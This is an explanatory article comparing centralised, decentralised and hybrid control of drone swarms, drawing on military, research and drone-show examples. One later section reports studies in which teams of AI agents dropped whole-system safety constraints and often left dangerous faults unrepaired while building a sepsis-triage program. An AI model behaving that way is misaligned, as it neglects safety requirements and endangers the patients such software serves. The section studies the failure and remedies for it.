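# Centralised, decentralised and hybrid control of autonomous swarms

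## What a swarm is and the main ways to control one

A swarm is a group of uncrewed machines that coordinate their actions towards a shared task. The machines may be aircraft, boats, ground vehicles or a mixture, and developers intend them for work such as searching for disaster victims, patrolling borders, clearing mines and overwhelming air defences. The word comes from biology, where flocks of birds and colonies of termites produce orderly group behaviour without a leader. Unlike a flock, a robotic swarm has an owner, who gives it a purpose and is responsible for what it does. Swarm control is the problem of how the owner can direct so many machines at once. The solutions range from a single computer that assigns every machine its tasks to groups in which no machine gives orders.

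### Swarms and crowds of drones

*Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines a swarm by whether its robots coordinate, not by how many there are (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020). It reports that some experts accept two machines as a swarm while others want at least 40. By the study's definition, the 1,218 drones in Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics hardly qualify, because an external computer commanded each one and the drones decided nothing. In a 2016 test, a US combat aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones whose software let them work out their own flight paths in the air. Air force planners, who were used to a flight plan for every aircraft, had to adjust to assigning the whole group a box of airspace.

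Drones that people fly one by one are even less like a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping one Predator, a large remotely piloted aircraft, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. A hundred Predators would need a hundred such crews, and the crews would have to do any coordinating.

*Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a sharper test, using the example of robots clearing a warehouse. If each robot picks a package at random, the robots cooperate because they share a goal, but two of them may head for the same box. They coordinate if each robot broadcasts which box it will fetch and the others adjust their plans in response; receiving the message is not enough. A central planner can also link the robots' decisions in this way, so a centrally controlled group can still be a swarm, provided that what one drone finds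 changes what the others do next. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli are slightly stricter, and think the group is arguably no longer a swarm if a human does the central planner's job.

### Command, control and autonomy

Command and control are different things, though armed forces usually mention them together. Command is the authority to set aims and limits, with responsibility for the result. Control is directing and correcting how the aims are carried out. For example, a coastguard officer exercises command by ordering a search of a bay before dark, forbidding flight near the cliffs and answering for the outcome. A person or machine exercises control by sending drone 7 to the north shore and recalling it when its battery runs low. Both command and control require orders to go out and reports to come back, which is why soldiers often add communications as a third C.

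In a swarm, much of the control passes to the machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that by the time a swarm takes off, people have already chosen the objective, gathered intelligence and set the conditions of use. After launch, the swarm arguably exercises tactical control over its own members, meaning that it directs their local movements in detail. They therefore look for human influence in the orders people give, the architecture that spreads those orders through the group, and the methods the machines use to work out the details among themselves.

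The operator can give quite specific orders (go to this area, look for red objects, form a boundary around them), pick a behaviour from a stored library, or fix the area and time within which the swarm may act. In 2020 the two authors thought it unreasonable to expect robots to execute an order like "take that hill". Software has since moved towards looser instructions. Karam and colleagues, for example, describe a system in which a large language model breaks a human instruction into subtasks and divides them among a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and a small quadrotor aircraft.

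Autonomy is the ability to carry out a function without further human input. The term describes individual functions more than whole machines, since a drone may navigate by itself but still need permission to release its cargo. A semi-autonomous unit acts by itself within set limits and leaves some decisions to a human.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a human's role in a machine's decisions. Suppose a rescue drone carrying a life ring detects what looks like a swimmer in trouble. With a human in the loop, the drone hovers, sends a picture and drops the ring only when the operator presses a button. With a human on the loop, it drops the ring by itself after ten seconds unless the operator cancels. If the operator looks away for a minute, a swimmer has to wait for the ring in the first case, while in the second the drone drops it even if there is no swimmer.

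US weapons policy uses the same terms, but inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that the governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised ones have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones have neither. Yet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes supervised weapons. Such inconsistency is behind the complaint in Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

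The policy is also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions (in the loop) to AI initiating them while humans monitor (on the loop). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

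### Four models, one search

In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, set out four models of swarm control, from the most centralised to the least. To compare them, suppose that twenty drones are searching a valley for a lost hiker, and that a map divides the valley into 100 squares. Partway through the search, drone 7 photographs a red rucksack and drone 12 crashes.

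Under **centralised control**, every drone sends its position, battery level and pictures to one planner, which gives each drone five squares to search. When the rucksack appears, the planner compares all the remaining drones and sends the best placed ones to the squares around it. It also reassigns drone 12's unsearched squares. Little effort is wasted, because the planner holds the whole map. However, the link must have room for twenty streams of data, and the search stops if the planner fails. Designers can reduce that last risk by naming successors. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a swarm in which the surviving robot with the lowest tail number takes over, though only robots with the necessary equipment can do so.

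**Hierarchical control.** Four squads of five drones each search a quarter of the valley, and a leader in each squad divides up its 25 squares. Drone 7 reports to its leader, which redirects the squad at once and sends a short notice to the higher controller. The higher controller can bring in drones from another squad only through that squad's leader. Less data crosses the long links, and losing a leader disrupts one squad rather than the whole search. Orders take longer to reach every drone as the swarm grows and more layers are added.

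In **coordination by consensus**, the drones decide without a planner, by voting or, in this case, by auction. Each drone bids its flying time to a square, and the lowest bid wins. Drone 7 announces the squares around the rucksack as urgent, and nearby drones with battery to spare win them. When drone 12 stops answering, its squares go back up for auction. The messages are only a few numbers long, so a low-bandwidth link is enough. However, agreement takes several rounds, and if a ridge blocks contact between two halves of the group, each half may assign the same square.

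In **emergent coordination**, the drones send each other no messages. Each follows a few rules about what it can see: keep away from the nearest drone, drift towards ground with no drone above it, circle over anything red, and join a neighbour that is circling. When drone 7 circles over the rucksack, the two drones within sight of it turn to join, but the rest of the group receives no information about the find. Neighbours gradually spread into the gap that drone 12 left. An enemy cannot disrupt the group by jamming radio links between drones, because there are none. But no machine records which squares have been searched, so some are searched twice and others not at all, and the operator cannot predict where any drone will be. Scharre also mentions stigmergy, in which insects communicate by changing their surroundings, as termites do when they build.

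No control model is best in every respect. Scharre expects a central or hierarchical planner to reach a good enough plan sooner, while a decentralised group reacts faster to events in front of it and is harder to cripple or hijack as a whole. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked architectures on resilience, predictability, the operator's influence, speed and technical sophistication, and also found none that led on all five. Their rankings are relative judgements drawn from literature and interviews, not measurements. They rate centralised designs as slow because they define speed by the delay between an operator's command and the swarm's response, which lengthens when every order passes through a controller, whereas Scharre is comparing how soon a swarm reaches a good enough plan.

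Their list of architectures also keeps centralised and hierarchical control but replaces Scharre's other two models with ensemble-level control, in which the operator broadcasts one command to the entire group and each robot works out its part, and behavioural control, in which the operator selects a stored behaviour. They list auctions and emergent coordination separately, as methods that could in theory work with any architecture. This arrangement is cleaner because Scharre's four models combine two choices, who receives the orders and how the machines work out the rest, and real systems can mix the options. Scharre describes a swarm that uses emergent coordination for close manoeuvres, central software agents for tasking groups, and people for strategy.

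### Three meanings of "centralised"

"Centralised" may refer to who makes a swarm's decisions, where the computing happens or how messages travel. A swarm that is centralised in one of these ways is often, but not necessarily, centralised in the others.

| Arrangement | Who decides the tasks | Where the computing happens | How messages travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner, pictures analysed on the drones | One planner | Planning at the centre, image analysis on board | Between each drone and the centre |
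| Drones pick their own tasks, pictures analysed on a server | Each drone | Task choice on board, image analysis at the centre | Between each drone and the server |
| "Shared world" | One procedure that plans for the whole group | A full copy on every drone | From drone to drone |
| Auction simulated on one computer | A separate bidding rule for each drone | One computer | Between each drone and that computer |

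Hu, Bruno and colleagues (2018), in *To Centralize or Not To Centralize*, built the first two arrangements at Cornell University with 12 small drones and a cluster of ten servers. They tested both kinds of task assignment with the computing done on the drones and with it done in the cluster. In their distributed version, each drone chose its own tasks from a list of open tasks kept on the servers, so a drone that lost its connection would have had no tasks to choose from.

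*Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (Rossi, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes the shared-world design, in which every unit runs the same central planning program on the same data, arrives at the same plan for the whole swarm and carries out only its own part. Engineers have used it for tracking with several drones, for teams of autonomous boats and for spacecraft formations. The loss of one machine doesn't stop the rest, but every unit must hear from every other, by relay if necessary, and Rossi and colleagues put the design in the class that uses the most bandwidth. If the units' data differ, their plans may differ too. A central computer can also run a distributed algorithm by simulating the exchange of messages, and for some problems this copes better with large numbers of units than a central algorithm would.

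"Distributed" is also ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence and Systems Theory*, a 2004 paper on cooperative robots, uses it for teams in which every robot processes its own data but one robot then makes the decisions. Karam and colleagues note that in networked control it often means that the units communicate, while "decentralised" means that they do not. They set that usage aside and classify systems by where decisions are made, which is the most useful convention for questions of authority. Under this convention, centralised control means that one planner gathers the information and tells each unit what to do, and decentralised control means that each unit decides for itself from what it senses and hears from others. Computing and communications need a separate description, particularly when a manufacturer advertises a swarm with "no single point of failure", because a swarm with decentralised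 decisions may still have a single point of failure in its radio network.

### Local autonomy under central monitoring

In hybrid control, the centre sets aims and limits and monitors the swarm, while the units decide the details locally. Mission command, a military doctrine, similarly has superiors set the purpose and subordinates choose the method. The case for hybrid control rests on the claim that large groups of machines can run on local autonomy under central monitoring. Four conditions have to hold. First, the designer must divide the decisions so that units can settle urgent matters alone and the centre keeps those that need an overview or a responsible human. Second, the link must be good enough to carry reports to the centre and corrections back, and the units need safe instructions for when it fails, since the swarm is then decentralised. Third, the monitor must notice trouble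 among dozens or hundreds of machines early enough to act; if the monitor is overloaded, the swarm has a human on the loop in name only. Fourth, the owner must be able to bear the losses from accidents, bad local decisions and enemies.

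## How a hybrid design divides decisions between centre and units

The argument for hybrid control is that a swarm has to make many kinds of decision, and neither the centre nor the units are well placed to make all of them. A drone about to hit a power line has a fraction of a second to turn, while a commander deciding whether to call off a search has minutes or hours and needs reports from every drone. A hybrid design assigns each decision according to how fast it must be made, who has the relevant information and how much harm a mistake would do. The units make quick, local, low-stakes decisions, and the centre makes slow, swarm-wide, high-stakes ones.

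### Speed, information and the cost of a mistake

A central decision takes time because the drone must send what it sees, the planner must work out a response and the order must travel back. If two drones approach each other at 10 metres per second each and detect each other when they are 10 metres apart, they have half a second for all of this. In *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs* (2026), a simulation of drones fighting wildfires, the central controller needed 0.26 seconds to calculate each step for ten drones, not counting radio delay. A typical drone control loop allows about 0.1 seconds. A simpler planner could handle more drones, but *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a 2026 review of research on very small drones, describes the delay as rising in proportion to the number of drones under central control and staying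 constant when drones coordinate with their neighbours.

Units that decide alone act faster but waste effort. In the wildfire simulation, the decentralised drones set off towards the fire earlier and suppressed it better, but each pursued its own objective without counting on its neighbours' contributions, so they dropped more water and ran their batteries lower. The central controller held drones back until a flight was worthwhile for the whole team. A drone can fly round a tree using only its own sensors, but it can't use them to judge whether the group is using too much water. Decisions about the group's resources therefore belong at the centre, as do those that depend on something no drone can sense, such as whether the owner will need the drones again tomorrow.

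A hybrid design also divides decisions by whether a mistake can be undone. A drone can choose its own route, because a slightly long one only wastes some battery and the drone can correct it a minute later. Grave decisions that can't be reversed, such as whether to fire at a vehicle, go to the centre, partly because people there may know things the drone doesn't and partly because someone has to be accountable for the result.

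The criteria sometimes conflict. Whether to shoot at an incoming aircraft is an urgent decision, which favours the unit, but also a grave one, which favours the centre. In hybrid designs, the centre settles the grave part before the mission by setting a rule, and the unit applies that rule when the situation arises. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) calls this anticipatory supervision, a term taken from Baum and Laux. The paper distinguishes it from synchronous supervision, in which the operator watches in real time, and from asynchronous supervision, in which the operator reviews actions afterwards and can change only what happens next. Anticipatory supervision needs no communication link when the unit acts, but it depends on whoever wrote the rule having foreseen the situation.

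### One reconnaissance mission

Suppose that a commander needs to know by dawn whether enemy vehicles are using any of three bridges over a river. Twelve drones will watch a 12-kilometre stretch of it, and two of them carry weapons. A hybrid design might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Time available | Who has the information | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
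| Avoiding a collision | Under a second | The drones involved | One or two drones | Each drone |
| Choosing a route | Seconds to minutes | The drone knows the obstacles, the centre knows the borders and air defences | A lost drone or a border incident | The drone, inside a corridor set by the centre |
| Who covers which stretch | Minutes | Mostly the centre | A gap in coverage | The centre at first, then neighbouring drones if a gap opens |
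| Changing the aim | Minutes to hours | The commander | A failed or pointless mission | The commander |
| Using force | Seconds to minutes | Partly the drone, partly the commander | Deaths, escalation | The commander |

Collision avoidance is easy to assign to the units, because two drones that swerve round the same pylon will have hit or missed each other before the centre could reply.

Choosing a route requires information from both levels. Drone 4 has no information about the border, so the centre marks out a corridor that keeps the drones away from a neighbouring country and a known missile battery. Inside the corridor, the drone can go round a bank of fog without approval, since the commander doesn't know the fog is there.

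Coverage is the hardest decision to assign to either the centre or the units. Before launch, the centre gives each drone a kilometre of river, because it has the whole map. An hour later, drone 9 disappears. Its neighbours could each extend their patrols by half a kilometre at once, or wait for the centre to compare all eleven remaining drones. The centre may well find a better plan, since it can take drone 2's fresh battery into account, but a bridge may go unwatched in the meantime. A sensible compromise is for the neighbours to fill the gap immediately and for the centre to rearrange the group later if it finds a better plan.

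A drone assigned to watch a bridge might photograph twenty trucks driving away from the river. Following them might be more valuable than watching the bridge, or they might be a decoy. The drone can't judge whether to follow them, because that depends on why the commander asked about the bridges. Its designer can give it limited discretion, such as permission to follow the trucks for up to five minutes while it requests instructions, but the commander decides whether to change the mission's aim.

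An armed drone detects what looks like a rocket launcher beside a road. Its camera has the best view of the object, but the commander has heard that refugees used the road the day before. In this mission, the drone keeps the object in sight, sends a picture and waits for a person to decide. If the object is a launcher, it may drive away during the wait.

Civilian designs divide decisions in a similar way. In *Architecture for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles based Autonomous Precision Agriculture Systems* (2026), a ground station plans the flight over the fields and loads the plan onto every drone. Each drone then monitors itself and decides how to carry out the plan. The station looks for paths with few turns because turning drains the batteries. *LAEI* (2026), another hybrid design, leaves perception, obstacle avoidance and the choice of action to each drone while trying to keep the swarm's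 behaviour consistent.

### Why the largest fleets rely on central planning

Gábor Vásárhelyi, a researcher in biological physics at Eötvös University in Hungary, has spent decades building drone swarms modelled on flocks of birds. His team flew 50 to 100 real quadcopters under decentralised control and simulated up to 5,000. In 2015 it founded a company, expecting decentralisation to be the future of drone swarms, but demand for large decentralised ones never developed. Customers wanted drone shows, so the company moved into that business and now develops Skybrush, an open-source program for controlling shows and swarms.

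Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone Swarms*, explains why central control came to dominate the market. A central planner can calculate every path in advance and repeat it exactly, which makes flights easier to test and certify, and failures easier to investigate. The drones can be simple and cheap because they don't need to communicate with each other or make complicated choices, and that saving matters to someone buying thousands of them. In a decentralised swarm, the operator specifies only the task, and the drones determine how to do it. The result makes sense locally but may be far from the best overall plan, and it is harder to predict. Each drone also has to handle its own emergencies. Vásárhelyi thinks people underestimate how hard this is to program, because human pilots correct odd behaviour without noticing.

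He also disputes a standard argument for decentralisation, that it copes easily with large numbers of drones because there is no central computer to overload. He finds scaling one of the hardest problems in practice, because many drones reacting to each other can behave chaotically.

Vásárhelyi recommends a hybrid for most practical systems, with central control as the default. He would decentralise only where there is a clear benefit, such as in last-minute collision avoidance, resolving local conflicts, cooperative tasks that really require adaptation, and the first processing of a drone's own sensor data.

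In centrally controlled drone shows, the centre makes almost all its decisions before takeoff. According to Skybrush's documentation, each drone follows its own stored flight path. The ground station doesn't steer the drones in real time, though the operator can take over any of them by radio, and the drones don't communicate with each other. Skybrush's *Running shows* adds that the operator uploads the paths together with a geofence, a boundary that limits where the drones may fly. Before a Texas show in which more than 10,000 drones formed a single image, designers repeatedly simulated the animations to check that the drones would keep a safe distance apart, as Global Times reported in *How a spectacular aerial show by China-US team brought Chinese drone tech to the fore*.

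The labels on record-breaking shows are even less reliable. In February 2026 the Chinese company EHang flew 22,580 drones over Hefei from a single computer (DroneXL, 2026). In May, three other Chinese companies flew 33,615. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* credits them with "distributed control", whereas TechRadar's *A breathtaking spectacle* uses the same event to illustrate centralised control. According to DroneXL, most large shows use several computers, each coordinating part of the fleet. On that account, "distributed" describes the computers on the ground, and the drones still don't set their own flight paths.

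Drone shows are strong evidence that central planning can handle very large fleets, but they are unusually easy missions. The script is fixed, the operator picks the site, and nobody is trying to stop the performance. A reconnaissance swarm has to respond to things its planners couldn't have known.

Even a scripted show can have too little local control. In Orlando in December 2024, the operator of a 500-drone show failed to send the file containing the final flight paths, and the show's position was 7 degrees out of line. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how drones collided as they moved into their first image. Many fell, and one struck and seriously injured a child. The error in central preparation affected the whole fleet, and drones able to dodge each other might have avoided some of the collisions. The pilot considered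 the steps needed to pause the show and recover the drones, and judged it safest to let the rest finish. In a hybrid design, the centre's power to stop the swarm is therefore of little use unless the units have a safe way to stop.

### Formations inside preset limits

In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Isaac Flanagan (2026) start from the war in Ukraine, where operators expect to lose contact with their drones. They foresee formations of air, ground and sea machines with "autonomy from launch". The machines would coordinate with each other, respond to changing conditions and choose among authorised actions within limits a commander had set. While communications stayed open, humans would monitor the machines and could retask them or abort the mission.

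More of the commander's work would therefore happen before launch. Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to specify what success looks like, which actions the machines may and may not take, and what they should do in unforeseen conditions. The limits would include boundaries, a time limit, permitted targets and criteria for aborting. In one of their examples, the commander authorises strikes on enemy armoured vehicles moving inside a defined corridor, but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Under that rule, the drone in the river mission could attack some vehicles without waiting for an answer.

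Petraeus and Flanagan recommend a structure similar to Vásárhelyi's, but with the opposite default. Vásárhelyi would keep a decision at the centre unless moving it to the units brought a clear gain. Petraeus and Flanagan would leave execution to the machines and have people decide when to escalate, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike serves the political aim. Operating conditions explain much of the difference. A drone show operator can count on a good link and gains a lot from predictability, while a commander under electronic attack can't rely on either.

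The hardest part of their proposal is keeping the reserved judgements separate from the delegated ones. A strike inside the corridor may still be politically disastrous, and a machine that chooses when to fire can't assess that. The commander has to make the political judgement in advance, for a whole class of targets and without seeing any of them. Petraeus and Flanagan accept that no algorithm can determine whether a strike will create more enemies than it removes. They also warn that opposing autonomous systems could answer each other's attacks within minutes, causing an escalation that no commander intended.

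Petraeus and Flanagan's essay is a forecast, and they say that autonomy from launch exists only in "fledgling form", with thousands of drones using AI-assisted targeting among millions under remote control. Their main example of a battle fought by machines, a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, involved no coordination between the machines. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand. Petraeus and Flanagan also complain that the United States has no joint doctrine for autonomous formations. After the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, they warned that the money wouldn't buy a fighting force without such a doctrine, as Small Wars Journal reported in May 2026.

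### The case for a stronger centre

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center, prefer a centralised design for missions in which failure could kill people or damage critical infrastructure. They argue that a human commander in such missions must be able to understand what the swarm is doing and override it. A central planner lets the commander do both from one place, because it holds the whole context of the mission, can explain its choices, and can send a changed plan to every unit at once. Its logic can be deterministic, which helps investigators afterwards, and there is less doubt about who was responsible. It can also match tasks to machines in a mixed fleet, where no single unit has information on what all the others can do.

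A decentralised swarm has no central controller through which an operator can intervene. If its behaviour emerges from many local interactions, an operator who wants to change it may have to work out which rules to change and then change them across the swarm. The classic weakness of a centralised swarm is that everything depends on one controller. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich think engineers can fix this by adding backup command nodes that take over automatically and a mesh network, in which messages can travel by several paths.

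They rate the three designs as follows. The asterisks mark ratings that already assume backup nodes and mesh networks.

| Design | Rated High | Rated Medium | Rated Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Predictability, human integration, efficiency, adaptability | Communication robustness*, fault tolerance* | Nothing |
| Decentralised | Communication robustness, fault tolerance | Efficiency | Predictability, human integration, adaptability |
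| Hybrid | Communication robustness, fault tolerance, efficiency, adaptability | Predictability | Human integration |

These ratings don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that centralised designs with redundancy outperform the alternatives on every metric. Both alternatives score higher on fault tolerance and communication robustness, even with the improvements included. Centralised and hybrid designs each receive four Highs, so the preference for central control depends on giving extra weight to human integration and predictability, which may be reasonable for a dangerous mission. The ratings are qualitative. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich describe them as consensus trends from comparative studies and case analysis, and they ran no trial of the three designs.

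The Low rating for human integration is the most damaging one for hybrids, and the least well supported. It puts them level with fully decentralised swarms, although the text says only that integration is more difficult than under central control. One of the paper's objections to decentralised swarms is that operators would have to deal with individual machines, constantly switching between the detail and the overall picture. In a hybrid, the operator can deal with the centre. Integration is still difficult, because the operator may see a drone do something that neither the operator nor the central planner chose, and have to work out why. Limits on human attention could make that worse with a large group. Together, these considerations suggest a rating between Low and High.

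"Adaptability" also has two meanings. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich rate decentralised control Low because changing the rules across a swarm is slower than sending out a new plan. Vásárhelyi rates decentralised control as faster because he compares how quickly drones adapt to local changes. Both can be right, since a centre is better at giving the swarm a new aim and a drone is better at avoiding a crane that wasn't on the map. Hybrid control tries to exploit this difference.

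Part of the dispute is over labels. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich propose, among other improvements to centralised control, delegated decision-making and "localized autonomy", which lets units make their own decisions within broad command parameters. They define a hybrid as central coordination of mission-level decisions with local autonomy for low-level behaviour. The two designs seem to differ little. They seem to want to defend a centre with undivided authority, which a hybrid can also have. The remaining disagreement is about what a unit should do when its link is working and a decision is neither trivial nor grave, such as how to respond to the patrol gap left by drone 9. Supporters of a strong centre would lean towards having the unit ask the centre first.

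### The case for self-reliant units

In *Designing for Doctrine*, Captain Thomas Enloe (2021), a US Air Force engineer, argues that a drone show is a tempting but bad model for a military swarm, because one system has to direct each drone to an exact position. Linking the drones is only a partial improvement if they then depend on a constant flow of data from each other. In either case, the drones are components of a single large system and can't do much if the data stops.

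Enloe compares this with a human pilot. A pilot whose satellite navigation fails can follow a coastline, and nobody needs to tell a pilot in formation to avoid hitting the leader. He wants drones to have the same basic skills. With an inertial navigation system (which estimates position from the drone's own movements), a known starting point, a map and an altimeter, a drone can fly somewhere and back within some margin of error. A few flocking rules would keep it near the others and prevent collisions. The commander would shape the group's behaviour through its size, fuel limits, stored manoeuvres and standing directives, such as following the edge of a country's airspace without crossing it. No drone would need to know about all the others, so losing several wouldn't disable the rest.

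An accident at a Fourth of July show supports his point about navigation. The operator told FLYING in *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* that several drones lost their satellite positions and went into emergency landing mode, even though they were still receiving commands on both the main and backup links. Of the 200 drones in the air, 55 ended up in a lake. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's backup command nodes wouldn't have helped, because the command links hadn't failed.

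Self-reliance has drawbacks that Enloe mostly does not discuss. According to Vásárhelyi's comparison, it requires more sensors and computing on every drone and makes the swarm harder to certify. Enloe does accept that execution may be less precise and considers this tolerable in war, but someone operating a show with thousands of drones above a crowd probably would not.

Like Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, however, Enloe is less of a purist than he first appears. He wants to keep satellite navigation and shared data where they are available, and he says any swarm should remain controllable and re-routable in flight. He is concerned with what a drone must be able to do alone, while Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich are concerned with who should have authority over it. A drone that can find its own way home can still follow a central planner's commands whenever it can receive them, so a designer can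 accept much of both arguments.

### Moving the line during a mission

If the units can work alone, the division of decisions can change. In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) propose a system that plans centrally in good conditions and shifts to local coordination under stress. In biology, "facultative" describes behaviour that an animal adopts when circumstances favour it. The shift can affect just part of a group. In a crowded warehouse, robots near a blockage could coordinate by local rules while the central planner kept directing the others.

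One approach decides when to shift between central and local control by comparing a penalty for each. In simplified notation, the penalty for central control is C = E + w·S, where E is the normal penalty for running the mission centrally, S is a list of current stresses (an overloaded planner, a crowded radio band, the risk that an enemy detects the signals) and w is the list of their weights. The penalty for local control is D = L + R, where L is the penalty for using less efficient local rules and R is the expected penalty for merging the units' maps and plans afterwards. The planner hands control to the units when C exceeds D by a set margin, and control returns to the planner when D exceeds C by a set margin.

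For example, suppose that E is 10, L is 14, R is 3 and both margins are 2. Local control then has a penalty of 17. The planner hands control to the units when the weighted stresses rise above 9, because the penalty for central control then exceeds 19. It takes control back only when the stresses fall below 5. Between 5 and 9, control stays where it is, which stops the group from switching back and forth whenever conditions fluctuate.

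Zhou and Hunt tested the idea in a simulation of robots that carry loads together. Their controller had an optimal central planner, a faster approximate one and a set of local rules. As the number of robots grew, the controller switched to the approximate planner when the optimal one finished fewer than 80 per cent of its batches in time, and to local rules when the approximate one finished fewer than 50 per cent. The switching was stable, but the simulation covered only planner overload, and it drew its running times and costs from distributions based on earlier benchmarks.

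Setting the weights is a bigger problem, because somebody has to decide how many seconds of planning time are worth a 1 per cent risk of detection, and Zhou and Hunt acknowledge that the two have no natural common unit. The answer depends on what the mission is for, so it is best for the commander to set it in advance as one of the mission's limits. Zhou and Hunt also point out that supervision becomes more demanding, because an operator needs to know which mode each part of the swarm is in and why. Returning to central control is even harder when the units cannot reach the centre, because they then have to judge for themselves when to rejoin it.

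### Coordinators in teams of software agents

Experiments with teams of software agents test the related assumption that a coordinator will keep a divided task within its overall limits. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical specifications less well. The agents concentrated on their own parts of the problem and dropped constraints that applied to the whole.

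Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible, so they had to choose a compromise. The standard team already had a coordinator, a project manager who divided the work among eight coders. The coders had no direct contact with each other. With the Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and about 5 points or less with two less capable models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

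Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and less likely to repair a dangerous fault they found. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage, but Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so this doesn't prove cause. Neither requiring the coders to report safety concerns to the manager nor having the manager review their work reliably closed the gap. The most dependable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The specification alone helped only modestly. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller, and testing and repair explained much less of them. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

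Only some of this carries over to drones. The software agents were language models, which could recognise a problem outside their own assignment and still fail to act on it. A drone running a collision-avoidance program can't fail in this way, because it doesn't consider problems outside its program. The agents also shared their files and had no physical deadlines, whereas drones may have a poor link and only seconds to act. The comparison is closer if language models divide up the swarm's tasks, as in the mixed robot team that Karam and colleagues describe. Heavy coordination would be a problem there too. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that hybrid teams of software agents needed an average of 44.3 rounds of reasoning, against 27.7 for centralised teams, 26.1 for decentralised ones and 7.2 for a single agent.

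Limits on individual units don't add up to a limit on the group. In the river mission, each drone may follow a suspicious vehicle for five minutes while it asks for instructions. If a convoy scatters in twelve directions, all twelve drones could leave the bridges at once without breaking this rule. The designer has to add a limit for the whole group, such as keeping at least one drone at each bridge, and assign a specific person or program to check it, with the authority to call drones back.

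## How units share out tasks with and without a central planner

When a drone drops out of a patrol, its neighbours can close the gap only if they don't all fly to the same spot. They need a way to decide which unit does which task, which is called task allocation. A central planner can calculate the allocation, or the units can bid against each other for tasks. Many swarms also use flocking rules, which control how units move around each other but don't assign tasks, and some use behaviour learned in simulation.

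### Central assignment

Take two units and two areas to search, where each unit has time for only one area. For every pairing, a scoring rule combines distance, battery level and the quality of the unit's sensors into one number:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Unit 2 | 9 | 1 |

The planner has to give each unit a different area so that the total score is as high as possible. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Here there are only two plans. Sending unit 1 to A and unit 2 to B scores 10 + 1 = 11. Swapping them raises the total to 9 + 9 = 18, because unit 1 loses one point and unit 2 gains eight.

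Each unit sends the central planner its position, battery level and equipment, and gets one task back. Ten units can be assigned to ten areas in 3,628,800 ways, but the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best plan without trying them all. In its modern versions, the work grows with the cube of the number of units, so planning for twice as many units takes roughly eight times as long.

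The calculation becomes much harder if each unit can do several tasks in a row. A unit's score for task B then depends on whether it has just come from task A, and the number of possible routes grows so quickly that planners usually produce a good plan instead of the best one. The plan also depends on the reports being recent and on the orders getting through.

A central planner with all the information can still plan badly. In the Cornell experiment, Hu and colleagues' central controller took tasks in the order they arrived and gave each one to the suitable drone that would use the least battery. This is a greedy method, which makes the best choice at each step without considering later ones. Given the scores above, if area A came up first, it would send unit 1 there and finish with 11.

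Even so, tasks finished sooner under central control than when drones chose for themselves, both with 12 real drones and in a simulation of 1,000. The centre took longer to hand out tasks as the swarm grew, and with 10,000 or more simulated drones most tasks had to wait, some for hundreds of milliseconds. Hu and colleagues also repeatedly cut off a random tenth of the drones. The centre detected which drones were missing and gave their tasks to others. The distributed version did neither, and its completed tasks took 56 per cent longer on average than under central control, while a further 18 per cent were never finished. The researchers ran this test on both real and simulated drones but don't say which the figures come from.

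However, the distributed version was a weak baseline. Each drone took the first task on the list that it had the sensors and battery for, and the drones did not share their positions or plans. Hu and colleagues suggest that exchanging this information with neighbours could narrow the gap.

### Auctions and the bundle algorithm

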